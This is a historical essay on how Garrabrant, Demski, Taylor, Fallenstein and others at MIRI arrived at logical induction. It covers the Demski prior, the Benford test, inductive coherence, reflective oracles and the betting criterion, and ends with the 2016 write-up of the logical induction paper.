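Σ μ(φ) log₂ P(φ) + Σ μ(φ) log₂(1 − P(φ))

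where the first sum runs over the sentences true in M and the second over the false ones. An adversary who knows P picks the model in which it scores worst, and Garrabrant chose the P whose worst score is highest. He proved that exactly one such P exists and that it is coherent. For uniqueness he used the taxi rule again: if two different assignments tied for best, combining them with the rule would produce a better one. He did not prove that the repairs lead to it.

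In December 2013 Garrabrant described the idea to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski answered that it was either wrong or equivalent to the proposal he had published in 2012 for the same problem. Garrabrant came to think Demski's proposal was the better one. He also realised that he had happened to meet almost the only other person working on the question.

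The Demski prior is defined by a process that builds a theory from random sentences. The process starts with the axioms and draws sentences at random forever, with shorter sentences more likely. It adds each sentence that is consistent with everything accepted so far and discards the rest. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the theory. These probabilities are coherent because the process almost surely settles every sentence without contradiction. Every sentence consistent with the axioms has a nonzero probability because it might be drawn first.

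No program can carry out the process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a program can search for contradictions for longer and longer, and its estimates converge to the probabilities the exact process would give. A reasoner has this property, called limit coherence, if its probability for each sentence converges as it thinks longer and the limiting probabilities are coherent.

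### A lower probability for B

In April 2014 Garrabrant and Demski started the first MIRIx group, in Los Angeles. MIRIx groups are local research groups run independently with MIRI's support. Theirs worked on logical uncertainty, especially Garrabrant's proposal, though he had not yet contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop.

By August they had given up on the proposal. They had noticed that when the reasoner learned "A implies B", its probability for B could fall sharply. This is the wrong direction for a reasoner that updates by conditioning. If B is true, "A implies B" is automatically true as well, so

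P(B | A → B) = P(B) / P(A → B) ≥ P(B).

If a reasoner assigns probability 40% to B and 80% to "A implies B", learning the implication should raise its probability for B to 50%, because B entails the implication. A reasoner that lowers the probability instead becomes more doubtful of B after confirming one of B's consequences. The reasoner also learns that a proof of the implication exists, which could be evidence about other things, but this gives no reason to expect a large drop.

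Demski's *The Two-Update Problem Part 1* described a more general difficulty. In all the proposals he and Garrabrant had examined, including his own, a reasoner could become certain of a sentence in two ways, by conditioning on it or by adding it to the axioms before constructing the probabilities. The two methods gave different results, and updating on a newly found proof did not look like conditioning. Demski connected this with a puzzle of Christiano's. Two agents want to know whether every number has some property, and they share a machine that checks the numbers one at a time, more slowly as they get larger. The agent with more computing power has already proved the small cases, so it learns nothing when the machine confirms them. The weaker agent can learn from each one, so it may become confident in the general claim sooner. Demski did not regard the puzzle as a formal paradox, but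 as far as he knew nobody had solved the underlying problem.

### The visit to MIRI and the Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski went to MIRI to talk with Nate Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. They presented the proposal even though they had abandoned it. At some point the group discussed giving probability 1/10 to a distant digit of π being 0. Garrabrant does not say who brought it up.

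The Demski prior is little help with that question, because its approximations can give a sentence an arbitrary probability until they find a proof or disproof, and then move to 0 or 1. Garrabrant soon proposed a different kind of goal to the Los Angeles group. On day n, an algorithm with limited running time would assign a probability to the nth sentence in a list of all sentences. On every infinite sequence of sentences whose truth looked random to any sufficiently fast program, the algorithm's probabilities should converge to the frequency of true sentences in that sequence.

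In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of fourteen forum posts from 2015, Garrabrant explained why he needed sequences of sentences. A program that searches through all proofs will eventually get any provable sentence right, so the questions have to get harder as the program gets more time. A reader asked whether the scheme assigned probabilities only to sequences. It does assign them to individual sentences, but its guarantee is only about the limit, so any particular answer can be badly wrong.

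Garrabrant made the goal concrete with sentences of the form "the first digit of Ackermann(n) is 1". The first two Ackermann numbers are 1 and 4, and the third is 3^3^...^3, a tower of more than seven trillion 3s. According to Benford's law, the leading digit of many naturally occurring numbers is 1 with frequency log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. An algorithm passes the Benford test if the probabilities it assigns to these sentences converge to that figure.

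The written version had to make an exception when n is a power of 10, since Ackermann(n) is then also a power of 10 and must start with 1. Garrabrant later changed the numbers so that 0.301 was the reasonable answer every time. The new sequence, 3↑ⁿ3, starts with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and then jumps to the tower of 3s. All its members are powers of 3, and mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow Benford's law. But it is only a conjecture that this sparse selection of them also follows the law, with no pattern a fast program could exploit.

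Anyone can pass the test by writing 0.301 into the program. Garrabrant wanted an algorithm that would find the right frequency for every such sequence without anyone pointing the sequence out, and Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, made this precise. Take a set of sentences that a fast program can recognise, all of them provable or disprovable. Let another fast program W, k bits long, select some of them, and let r be the proportion of true sentences among the first m it selects. The set is an "irreducible pattern" with probability p if some constant c guarantees

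|r − p| < c k √(log log m) / √m

for every W and every m from 3 upwards. The bound shrinks slowly enough that a series of independent coin flips would almost surely stay within it. An algorithm passes the generalised Benford test if its probabilities converge to p on every irreducible pattern.

### Six months of failure

Garrabrant says the group thought about the problem "quite a bit" for the next six months and repeatedly failed. He later wrote up one failed attempt because he found it instructive. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) adapted Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program consistent with the data and favours short ones. To answer question N, the algorithm computes the true answers to a much smaller number of early questions. It then draws random programs, with short ones more likely, until it finds a fast one that gets them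 all right, and copies that program's guess for question N.

The group expected this to work because a program that guessed badly on the Benford sentences would be more likely to survive if it were modified to answer "yes" to them 30.1% of the time. Over enough questions, that advantage would outweigh the extra length of the modified program. But the algorithm keeps only programs that answer every question correctly, which favors programs whose answers agree with each other.

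Suppose an early question asks whether two huge numbers, one much larger than the other, agree on whether their first digit is 1. If both digits are treated as random, the answer is "yes" with probability 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.58. A later question asks whether the larger number starts with 1. By then the first digit of the smaller number can be computed, and a program keeps its record perfect only if its new answer fits its old guess. When the smaller number starts with 1, the surviving programs output "yes" to the later question about 58% of the time, and otherwise about 42% of the time, although the right figure is 30% in both cases.

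A commenter, apparently Demski, pointed out that Garrabrant's original example did not quite establish this. Garrabrant suggested restricting the algorithm to these two kinds of question, and the commenter worked through that version and agreed. The commenter also said the two had discussed the problem extensively in person, so the post contains only part of their exchange. Garrabrant believed that any algorithm that scored programs on all their answers together would fail in the same way, but he had not proved it.

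### The algorithm of March 2015

In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed the test, which he describes as "really hacky and ugly". It treats each candidate probability P for sentence N as a position that a critic attacks and a defender defends. The critic picks a program Y that recognises a class of sentences including N, and the defender picks a program X that recognises another such class. The algorithm takes the sentences that belong to both classes and counts those it has time to settle, in order, until it reaches one it cannot settle. If it counts Q sentences and finds a fraction F of them true, the objection to P has size

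max( K(X), |F − P| √Q / (K(Y) √(log log Q)) )

where K is the length of a program in bits. The algorithm returns the P for which the critic's best objection, after the defender's best reply, is smallest.

Suppose N belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and a program Z recognises that pattern. If P is close to p, the defender can always choose Z, and the definition of an irreducible pattern keeps every objection below a fixed size. If P stays some distance from p, the critic can choose Z. The defender then has to use either a long program, which makes K(X) large, or one of a limited number of short ones, for which the mismatch between F and P is weighted more heavily as Q grows. The objection eventually exceeds any fixed size, so the algorithm has to choose values of P closer and closer to p.

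Garrabrant knew that writing this up would be a chore, so he asked Luke Muehlhauser whether he could spend the summer at MIRI turning it into a paper. He became a MIRI contractor instead. In May he attended his first MIRI workshop, which set aside time for writing posts for a new research forum, and posting became a major way he kept himself motivated. He described the series as a paper he was trying to write, and warned readers to expect typos because he wanted to post quickly. MIRI released the finished paper on 30 September 2015. It has six authors, including Demski and two others from UCLA, although Garrabrant remembers finding the algorithm himself.

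### Why the two methods would not combine

While he was writing, Garrabrant noticed that the new algorithm's probabilities might not converge even for a single sentence. The algorithm considers each sentence only once, so to get repeated probabilities for the same one he used ψ, then "not not ψ", then "not not not not ψ", and so on. These probabilities converge to 1 if ψ is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable. If the axioms leave ψ undecided, the proof does not rule out that the probabilities never converge. He adjusted the framework so that it could also describe the Demski prior, and set out to find one algorithm that was coherent in the limit and passed the Benford test. The paper ends with the open question of whether such an algorithm exists.

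The two requirements are compatible. As Garrabrant explained in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the Benford test concerns only sentences that are provable or disprovable. An algorithm that passes it already gets those right in the limit, so it only has to give coherent limits to the independent sentences, the ones the axioms leave undecided. Using the Demski prior for those and the March algorithm for the rest would be enough, but no program can tell which sentences are independent, and waiting for a proof does not help because one may turn up after any length of time. Averaging the two methods would not work either, because the prior's early guesses would pull the average away from the right frequency and the March algorithm's answers on independent sentences might never settle.

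Garrabrant hoped that aiming for both at once would force him to find something less makeshift. In July 2015, at MIRI's first summer fellows programme, he defined an intermediate goal that he later called inductive coherence. He posted a first version on 14 August under the name "uniform coherence", and soon rewrote it so that people could start work without reading anything else.

Limit coherence allows a reasoner to ignore the links between sentences until it has settled each one separately. Inductive coherence requires it to pick up some of them earlier. In the version that *Inductive Coherence* gives, Mₙ(φ) is the probability the reasoner gives to φ at stage n, and a sequence of sentences is quickly computable if a program can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n. A reasoner is inductively coherent if:

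1. its probability for a contradiction goes to 0;
2. Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and each φₙ provably implies the next;
3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) goes to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the three sentences is true, even if they don't settle which.

For each n, the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof shorter than n" is provable, though the proof may be very long. The probability that an inductively coherent reasoner assigns to the nth sentence at stage n must approach 1 as n grows, even if the reasoner has not found the proof by then. A reasoner that is only limit-coherent could remain unsure of each new sentence until it found the proof.

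A commenter worried that the definition would make the reasoner certain of every true generalisation, which would have caused the problem that participants in the July 2013 workshop had found. Garrabrant replied that the probability of each new instance must approach 1, but the probability that all instances hold need not. The commenter agreed and called the objection a "silly mistake".

Garrabrant had no algorithm that met the definition, but Fallenstein found that one already existed. In 2014, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant had modified the Demski prior to draw random programs instead of random sentences. Each program outputs a possibly infinite list of sentences, which the process accepts or rejects as a whole.

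The proof came out of discussions between Fallenstein, Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, and Garrabrant credits it mainly to Fallenstein. The argument for the third condition uses a program that lists every sentence of the form "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true". The program has a fixed length, so as the number of draws grows, the process becomes almost certain to draw it. Every sentence on the list is provable, so the process accepts the list once it has found the contradictions in any conflicting lists it drew earlier. Specifying φₙ or its negation takes only about log n bits, so with 2ⁿ draws the process almost certainly tries both. It then has to accept one of them, and likewise for ψₙ and χₙ. Since it has already accepted that exactly one of the three is true, their probabilities must add to nearly 1.

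Garrabrant remembers this happening a couple of months after he set the goal in July. The proof was online by 23 August, nine days after he posted his first definition. Fallenstein and Garrabrant were already discussing the subject in person, and the modified prior was a year old, so the quick answer may not be a success for posting open problems.

The new result did not join the two halves. *Inductive Coherence* uses the example of a distant digit of π being 7, but gives no reason to expect an inductively coherent reasoner to assign this a probability of 10%. The two-update problem also remained, and another post, *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior*, argued that the prior lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction when used to learn from observations.

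### Forecasters that can abstain

In November 2015 Garrabrant presented a much cleaner algorithm for the Benford test at a seminar in Berkeley. It used sleeping experts, an idea from machine learning in which an algorithm draws on many forecasters and each can "sleep", or make no prediction, on any day. A forecaster can specialise in the Benford sentences, and the algorithm scores it only on those. The Solomonoff approach had failed because it scored each program on all its answers, which gave programs an incentive to match new answers to old guesses. Letting forecasters sleep removed that incentive.

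Garrabrant also noticed that reflective oracles could produce a similar effect. A forecaster with access to one can find out what the whole group predicts and make the same prediction, so that it neither gains nor loses relative to the others that day.

He joined MIRI full time in December. Around then he devised a stronger test that his algorithm failed, probably the one in *Benford Test with Gaps*, which was posted by 30 December. The test in that post mixes undecidable sentences into the random-looking sequence, so some questions never receive an answer. This brought the Benford test closer to limit coherence, which is largely about such sentences. When he posted it, he knew of no algorithm that passed, and he had proved that a similar but stronger requirement was impossible to meet.

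He solved the stronger test in January 2016, using a lemma that Taylor had proved for a separate project, and he and Taylor began a paper. This appears to be *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), published in April. The paper does not attribute its lemmas to individual authors, so one cannot tell which was Taylor's.

The paper is about forecasters who learn the results of their predictions after longer and longer delays, or never. Suppose they predict one fair coin flip once, the next ten times, the next a hundred times, and so on, and see each result only after making all their predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%, which gets a squared-error penalty of ¼ per prediction. A gambler who always says "heads" gets a penalty of 0 or 1. But each flip accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions so far, so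 whenever the latest one comes up heads, the gambler's average penalty falls to at most 0.1, well below ¼. This happens about half the time, forever, so comparing total penalties never identifies the better forecaster.

Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on selected predictions, each made after the result of the previous selected one was known. The gambler then gets only one scored bet per flip and gradually falls behind. If some forecaster gives the best possible predictions on a sequence, and all the results it predicts are eventually revealed, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's. EvOp may use very few of its observations, so it can take extremely long to converge, and they wrote that calling their bounds on the time weak "is an understatement". They also had no reason to expect its probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to 1, as the Demski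 prior's do.

### Elapsed time and thinking time

Thirty-one months passed between the taxi post and the use of Taylor's lemma, but Garrabrant worked for MIRI full time for only the last two. He was a doctoral student for most of the period and a MIRI contractor from the spring or summer of 2015. None of the posts or papers gives hours of work, and the six months of failure on the Benford test included other work. Demski wrote in his post on the two-update problem that he and Garrabrant had been thinking about it "quite a bit" the previous autumn, probably in 2014.

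The dates show how long each written goal lasted. The Benford test took roughly half a year to pass, inductive coherence took less than two months, and the stronger Benford test took a few weeks. The goals differed in difficulty, and by the end Garrabrant had more colleagues and more time, so the shrinking intervals don't show which of these helped most. The goal of combining the two methods dated from around May 2015 and was still open in February 2016, when he noticed that he could express both requirements as a single condition about betting.

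## February 2016: the betting criterion and the proof found the same day

While walking to work in February 2016, Garrabrant saw how to combine the two goals he had been pursuing separately. A reasoner whose probabilities failed the Benford test would lose money to one kind of gambler, and a reasoner that was not coherent in the limit would lose money to another. Both goals were therefore covered by the single requirement that no gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees the probabilities each day and bets whenever he likes should be able to win without limit. By the end of the day, Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor had shown that an algorithm could meet a slightly weaker version of this requirement, and that the weaker version was enough for both goals.

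### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues state the requirement in terms of a stock market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n is the price Pₙ(φ) at which it has to buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants.

A "deductive process" is a program that outputs a growing list of proven sentences. For example, on day n it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and assigns "true" to every sentence on that day's list.

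A trader is a betting strategy. For each day, it specifies how many shares of finitely many sentences to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices through that day. If it buys s shares of φ on day n (a negative s means selling), the trade is worth s × (1 − Pₙ(φ)) in worlds where φ is true and −s × Pₙ(φ) in the others. A trader is efficient if a program can output its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

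Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the total value in world W of a trader's first n days of trades. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and a reasoner with such prices is a logical inductor.

If the market always prices both φ and "not φ" at $0.40, a trader can buy one share of each for $0.80 every day, and exactly one of the two is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader makes $0.20 a day without risk, so it exploits the market. This works without a proof or refutation of φ, so it also covers sentences that the axioms leave undecided, where bets would never settle if payouts required a proof.

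Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example with two sentences, φ and ψ, where neither is provable but "φ or ψ" is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A trader can also exploit prices that never settle. If the price of φ keeps falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, the trader can buy one share after each fall and sell it after the next rise, without forecasting either.

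A different trader profits from a market that fails the Benford test. If the market prices each of the Benford sentences at $0.50, the trader sells shares at that price and pays out $1 on about 30.1% of them, for an average gain of $0.199 per share.

But the seller cannot sell a share every day, because the proofs may come long after the bets. Until they do, there may be a plausible world in which every sentence it has sold is true. Its net worth in that world would fall by $0.50 with each sale, without any lower bound. So it has to sell one share, wait until the deductive process settles the sentence, and then sell the next. It can still lose money for a while through bad luck, but the losses are bounded because the frequency of true sentences converges to 0.301. Garrabrant had used nearly the same method in January to compare forecasters whose results arrive late.

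### A price at which nobody trades

Garrabrant told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office about the idea. His first version of the requirement did not restrict how gamblers respond to prices, so no market could have met it. Garrabrant and colleagues explain the difficulty with a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price is below $0.50. A gambler can buy χ when its price is below $0.50, in which case χ is true, and sell it otherwise, in which case χ is false. Either way he gains at least $0.50, so with an endless supply of such sentences he can exploit any market.

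Taylor was the first to point out that continuity would help. Suppose the gambler has to change his order gradually as the price changes. He buys one share at $0.49 or less, sells one at $0.51 or more, and in between buys (0.50 − p)/0.01 shares at price p. At $0.495 he buys half a share, and at $0.50 he neither buys nor sells, so the market can set the price at $0.50 and lose nothing to him. With the abrupt gambler there is no such price, because he jumps from buying one share to selling one.

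A continuous trader can switch from buying to selling over a price change of a millionth of a cent, but it cannot respond to prices with infinite precision. Garrabrant and Taylor also had to check that such traders could still catch the two original failures. In the first case, a trader can buy shares of φ and "not φ" in proportion to how far their combined price falls short of $1. At $0.40 each the shortfall is $0.20, so it buys a fifth of a share of each and makes $0.04 a day. The seller of Benford sentences can taper off its sales as the price falls from $0.40 to $0.35. Both traders make less than their abrupt versions would, but their winnings still grow without limit if the mistake persists.

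### From one trader to all of them

With several sentences, changing the price of one can change a trader's demand for another, so the market has to find all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. This also holds in higher dimensions. If a trader's strategy for the day involves k sentences, a list of their prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. The map changes each price according to the rule

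new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price + shares of φ the trader would buy))

The map raises the prices of sentences the trader wants to buy and lowers the prices of those it wants to sell. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but it works. If the map leaves a price unchanged, the trader either does not trade that sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0. The trader cannot profit in any of these cases, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

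Brouwer's theorem does not give a method for finding the point, and the exact prices may be irrational. The algorithm therefore tries lists of rational prices until it finds one that limits the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. For each list, it has only finitely many cases to check because the trader bets on finitely many sentences. Some list must pass because a small change in prices changes the gain only slightly. The trader's total gain over all days never exceeds $1.

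This defeats one trader known in advance. To defeat every efficient trader, the algorithm combines them into one. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program if it exceeds the running time its polynomial allows. Every efficient trader appears on this list. If the algorithm simply added up their trades, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited winnings. It therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's trades whenever the copy could otherwise lose more than its budget in a plausible world.

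The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^−(k+b) in the combination. In the worst case, every copy loses its whole budget, and the combined trader loses

Σ b × 2^−(k+b) = 2

dollars, where the sum is over all k and b. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could as well. The combined trader would then also win without limit, because the other copies could cost it at most $2. But the prices never let it win more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market. On day n the algorithm includes the first n traders, works out the combined strategy, and sets prices against it.

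The same figures show that the guarantee is weak. The copy of trader k with budget b must win less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If the trader that makes $0.20 a day from the two $0.40 prices is third on the list, its $1 copy must win less than $48, so the market can make that mistake on fewer than 240 days after the trader joins. If it is hundredth, the limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and proved that part of the problem is unavoidable. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence, how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of it, because one could use that program to decide whether any given sentence is provable.

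### What else traders can catch

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people had wanted in a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and it turned out to have ten more. The arguments follow the same pattern, showing that if the prices kept ignoring a regularity that a fast program could find, some trader would make money from it.

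A very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no single proof covers all inputs. For each n, running the program on input n would prove that its output is one of these, but this may take far more than n days. A logical inductor's probability on day n for the nth such statement still approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying these statements below $1 and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

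Sentences like χ no longer cause problems. If the nth sentence in a sequence asserts that its own price on day n is below $0.80, those prices converge to $0.80 and end up so close to it that no efficient trader can profit by predicting which side they will fall on. Yudkowsky and Christiano's group had found a similar answer in 2012, but no program could compute it.

Logical inductors also trust their later beliefs. Roughly, conditional on its eventually giving φ a probability above 95%, a logical inductor already gives φ a probability of at least 95%. The exception is paradoxical sentences, where it can know that its later self will be wrong. This trust is a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem prevents in systems that rely on proof. But it doesn't give an agent a way to approve its successors, because a logical inductor assigns probabilities and does not choose actions.

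A logical inductor may never become certain of a true general statement, even after seeing every instance of it confirmed. Sawin and Demski had proved in 2013 that no reasoner can combine this kind of certainty with several of the properties that logical inductors have.

### Reflective oracles

Taylor took the idea of using continuity from reflective oracles, which she had helped to develop. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies to introduce the problem. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. Two programs that know each other's code cannot predict each other by simulation, because the simulation would never end. Even if they could predict each other correctly by some other means, they could not each stick to one side, because one of them would gain by switching.

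A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 50%, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can answer yes half the time, because the program then returns 1 with probability exactly 50% and a random answer is allowed.

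An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1, whose values u₀ and u₁ lie between 0 and 1. It describes a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is more than ½. If action 1 is worth 0.7 and action 0 is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65 and the agent takes action 1. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium against each other, and that for any Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player chooses heads half the time.

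The idea had at least two starting points. Fallenstein (2014) published a version in the language of set theory that November, in *Topological truth predicates*, inspired by Christiano's 2012 reflection principle and by the way game theory lets players randomise. In the comments, Christiano worried that few people would follow the post in that form. He described a version that used programs, which he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop. He only vaguely remembered it when he read the post, and found it by searching his old emails. This earlier version had not been published, and Fallenstein had apparently arrived at a similar idea without knowing of it.

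Slepnev, whose cooperating programs had started the work on FairBot, asked in the same thread whether Fallenstein's agents would betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein replied that they would, and added that this was not a recommendation.

Fallenstein switched to programs in a follow-up post. Taylor later announced a draft of the joint paper in *probabilistic oracle machines and nash equilibria*, where she credited this kind of oracle to Christiano's comment and the equivalence to Nash equilibria to an earlier comment of her own. Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015) simplified the definition after another exchange with Christiano and help from Matt Elder on the details. By March there were enough posts for Taylor to summarise them in order in *Forum Digest* (2015), which also notes some of the suggestions that led from one post to the next.

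The mathematical choice that mattered in February 2016 had already come up in the exchange with Christiano. He suggested that Brouwer's theorem might be enough to prove that reflective oracles exist, because a program's behaviour depends continuously on the oracle's answers. Fallenstein pointed out that the answer to "is the probability greater than p?" jumps as the probability passes p. With exact questions like this, the proof seemed to need Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's that allows a range of answers at the jump. Reflective oracles keep the jump and randomise there, whereas logical induction requires traders to smooth it out, so Brouwer's theorem is enough.

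Reflective oracles are still useful in game theory. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them to construct strategies for players who know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, and a program can approximate those strategies ever more closely.

### Older theories of betting

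Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 had already used betting to justify the laws of probability. If a person's probabilities break those laws, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together guarantee a loss. The two shares at $0.40 are an example of such a set, called a Dutch book. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for someone who is uncertain about logic. As the philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990, a bookmaker can make one just by knowing a logical fact that the other person does not. Eells called for a weaker standard, as Ian Hacking had in 1967.

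Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by limiting how long the bookmaker can think and by tolerating finite losses. They describe Dutch book arguments as a key inspiration, and also credit Aaronson's 2013 argument that any account of logical uncertainty has to consider how hard things are to compute. They note that their approach closely resembles 2012 work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who had used a prediction market as a learning algorithm. Garrabrant mentions none of these in his own history, where he says the gamblers came from looking for what his two tests had in common. The accounts are compatible, since the basic Dutch book argument is well known to people who study probability, but they don't show how much he was thinking about it on the walk.

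The closest precedent for the proof is the method in *Defensive forecasting* (2005), which Garrabrant and colleagues do not mention in their review of related work. The paper describes a game between a Skeptic, who bets, and a Forecaster, who sets the price. In each round, the Skeptic announces how much he would bet at every possible price, as a continuous function. The Forecaster then names a price, and the players learn the outcome afterwards. The Forecaster can always stop the Skeptic's capital from growing by choosing a price at which the bet is zero. If there is no such price, the Skeptic must be buying at every price or selling at every price, and the Forecaster can choose 1 if he is buying or 0 if he is selling.

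This is Taylor's continuity argument for a single sentence. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends it to many dimensions, which a market for many sentences requires. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the method to a lemma by Leonid Levin and a version that Akimichi Takemura obtained in 2004. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) also dealt with Skeptics whose bets are discontinuous. He blurred their bets to make them continuous and allowed the Forecaster to choose prices at random. His paper therefore connects the two remedies that MIRI's researchers later used in logical induction and reflective oracles.

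So the step that made Garrabrant's criterion achievable had been published about a decade earlier. The older work did not solve his whole problem, because in the basic forecasting game each bet is settled before the next round. In a market in logical sentences, bets can stay open for a very long time or forever, so the criterion values a trader's holdings in every plausible world. But someone who knew the literature on defensive forecasting could have made Taylor's suggestion. Garrabrant traces it to reflective oracles, so he and Taylor probably rediscovered the method.

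### What Garrabrant found alone

Garrabrant alone seems to have had the idea that one condition about gamblers would cover both tests. Without it, MIRI would still have had a separate algorithm for each test and no obvious way to combine them. The problem of combining them had been public since the Benford paper came out in September 2015, and there is no sign that anyone else had solved it, though very few people were trying.

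But he had not come up with the two tests alone. Limit coherence was a property of Demski's prior, and the Benford test followed a conversation at MIRI. His work on them had also taught him to let forecasters abstain and to deal with late or missing results, both of which traders do. Without this earlier work, he could have thought of the same condition about gamblers without having any particular reason to think it solved anything.

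Without continuity, no market could have satisfied his condition. He might well have found the remedy himself, since he had already noticed in November that reflective oracles could help with abstaining forecasters. But talking to colleagues at least saved time, because he told the whole office at once, and someone there had been working on the same kind of circularity, on and off, since April 2013.

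Garrabrant is the only person known to have described that day in any detail. His account of Taylor's part is fairly credible because he credits her with a step he could have claimed. Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* is mostly about other matters and very critical of the organisation, but she counts reflective oracles and logical induction among her best research. She describes research at MIRI as turning interesting conversations into rigorous mathematics. Neither says who contributed which part of the proof, which Garrabrant says they worked out together.

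## Writing up and reviewing logical induction, 2016 to 2020

After the February 2016 proof, Garrabrant and his colleagues took about six months to write up logical induction and decide to publish it. During that time, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked experts to review MIRI's recent papers. Most of the reviewers judged the two partial results without seeing the result that combined them.

### Six months of drafting

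Garrabrant says those months went into making the theory clean. The algorithm hardly needed improving, because the first one they found already had nearly all the properties in the final paper. He and Taylor may not have known this in February. On the day of the proof they checked the two original goals, and Garrabrant does not say when they found the other properties.

MIRI (2016) said in *Ask MIRI Anything*, an online question session that October, that the logical induction paper went through several rounds of writing and review, which changed its notation, terminology, theorem statements and proof methods. Other people read drafts and pointed out passages that were wrong or unclear. MIRI often had outsiders check its proofs and citations, so its unpublished work could still get some outside criticism.

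Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director and one of the paper's authors, described the paper in his *2018 update our new research directions* as evidence that the authors had become less confused. He added that writing it had made them even less confused, though he gave no example. His remark is consistent with Garrabrant's, since people can learn a lot about an algorithm without changing it. But at the question session someone, apparently Soares, had named the time spent on writing as a candidate for MIRI's biggest mistake of the year. The speaker said that the paper had been important to get right, but that they could probably have written less of it, and faster.

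The order of the authors changed shortly before release. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, listed the forthcoming paper under Garrabrant, Taylor, Andrew Critch, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and himself. When MIRI announced it on 12 September, Garrabrant was still first, but the other four were in alphabetical order, which put Taylor last. The earlier order may have reflected each person's contribution, and the final order does not show Taylor's part in the original proof. Demski and Fallenstein, who had both worked on inductive coherence, were not listed as authors.

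The logical induction paper ran to 130 pages, and MIRI released an abridged version with it. Nine days later, Garrabrant and colleagues also posted it to an archive for research on computational complexity. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant 2017), a 15-page account, appeared in the proceedings of a conference on rationality and knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues were still revising the full paper in December 2020. The revised abstract opens with the same description of the algorithm as in September 2016, so the central claim seems to have stayed the same, though an abstract would not show corrections to the proofs.

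### A solved problem presented as open

For much of the six months, the group was unsure whether to make the result public. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, as writing that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. She found this caution striking for a result that involved a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. The general worry at MIRI was that a better theory of reasoning might also help people build more capable AI.

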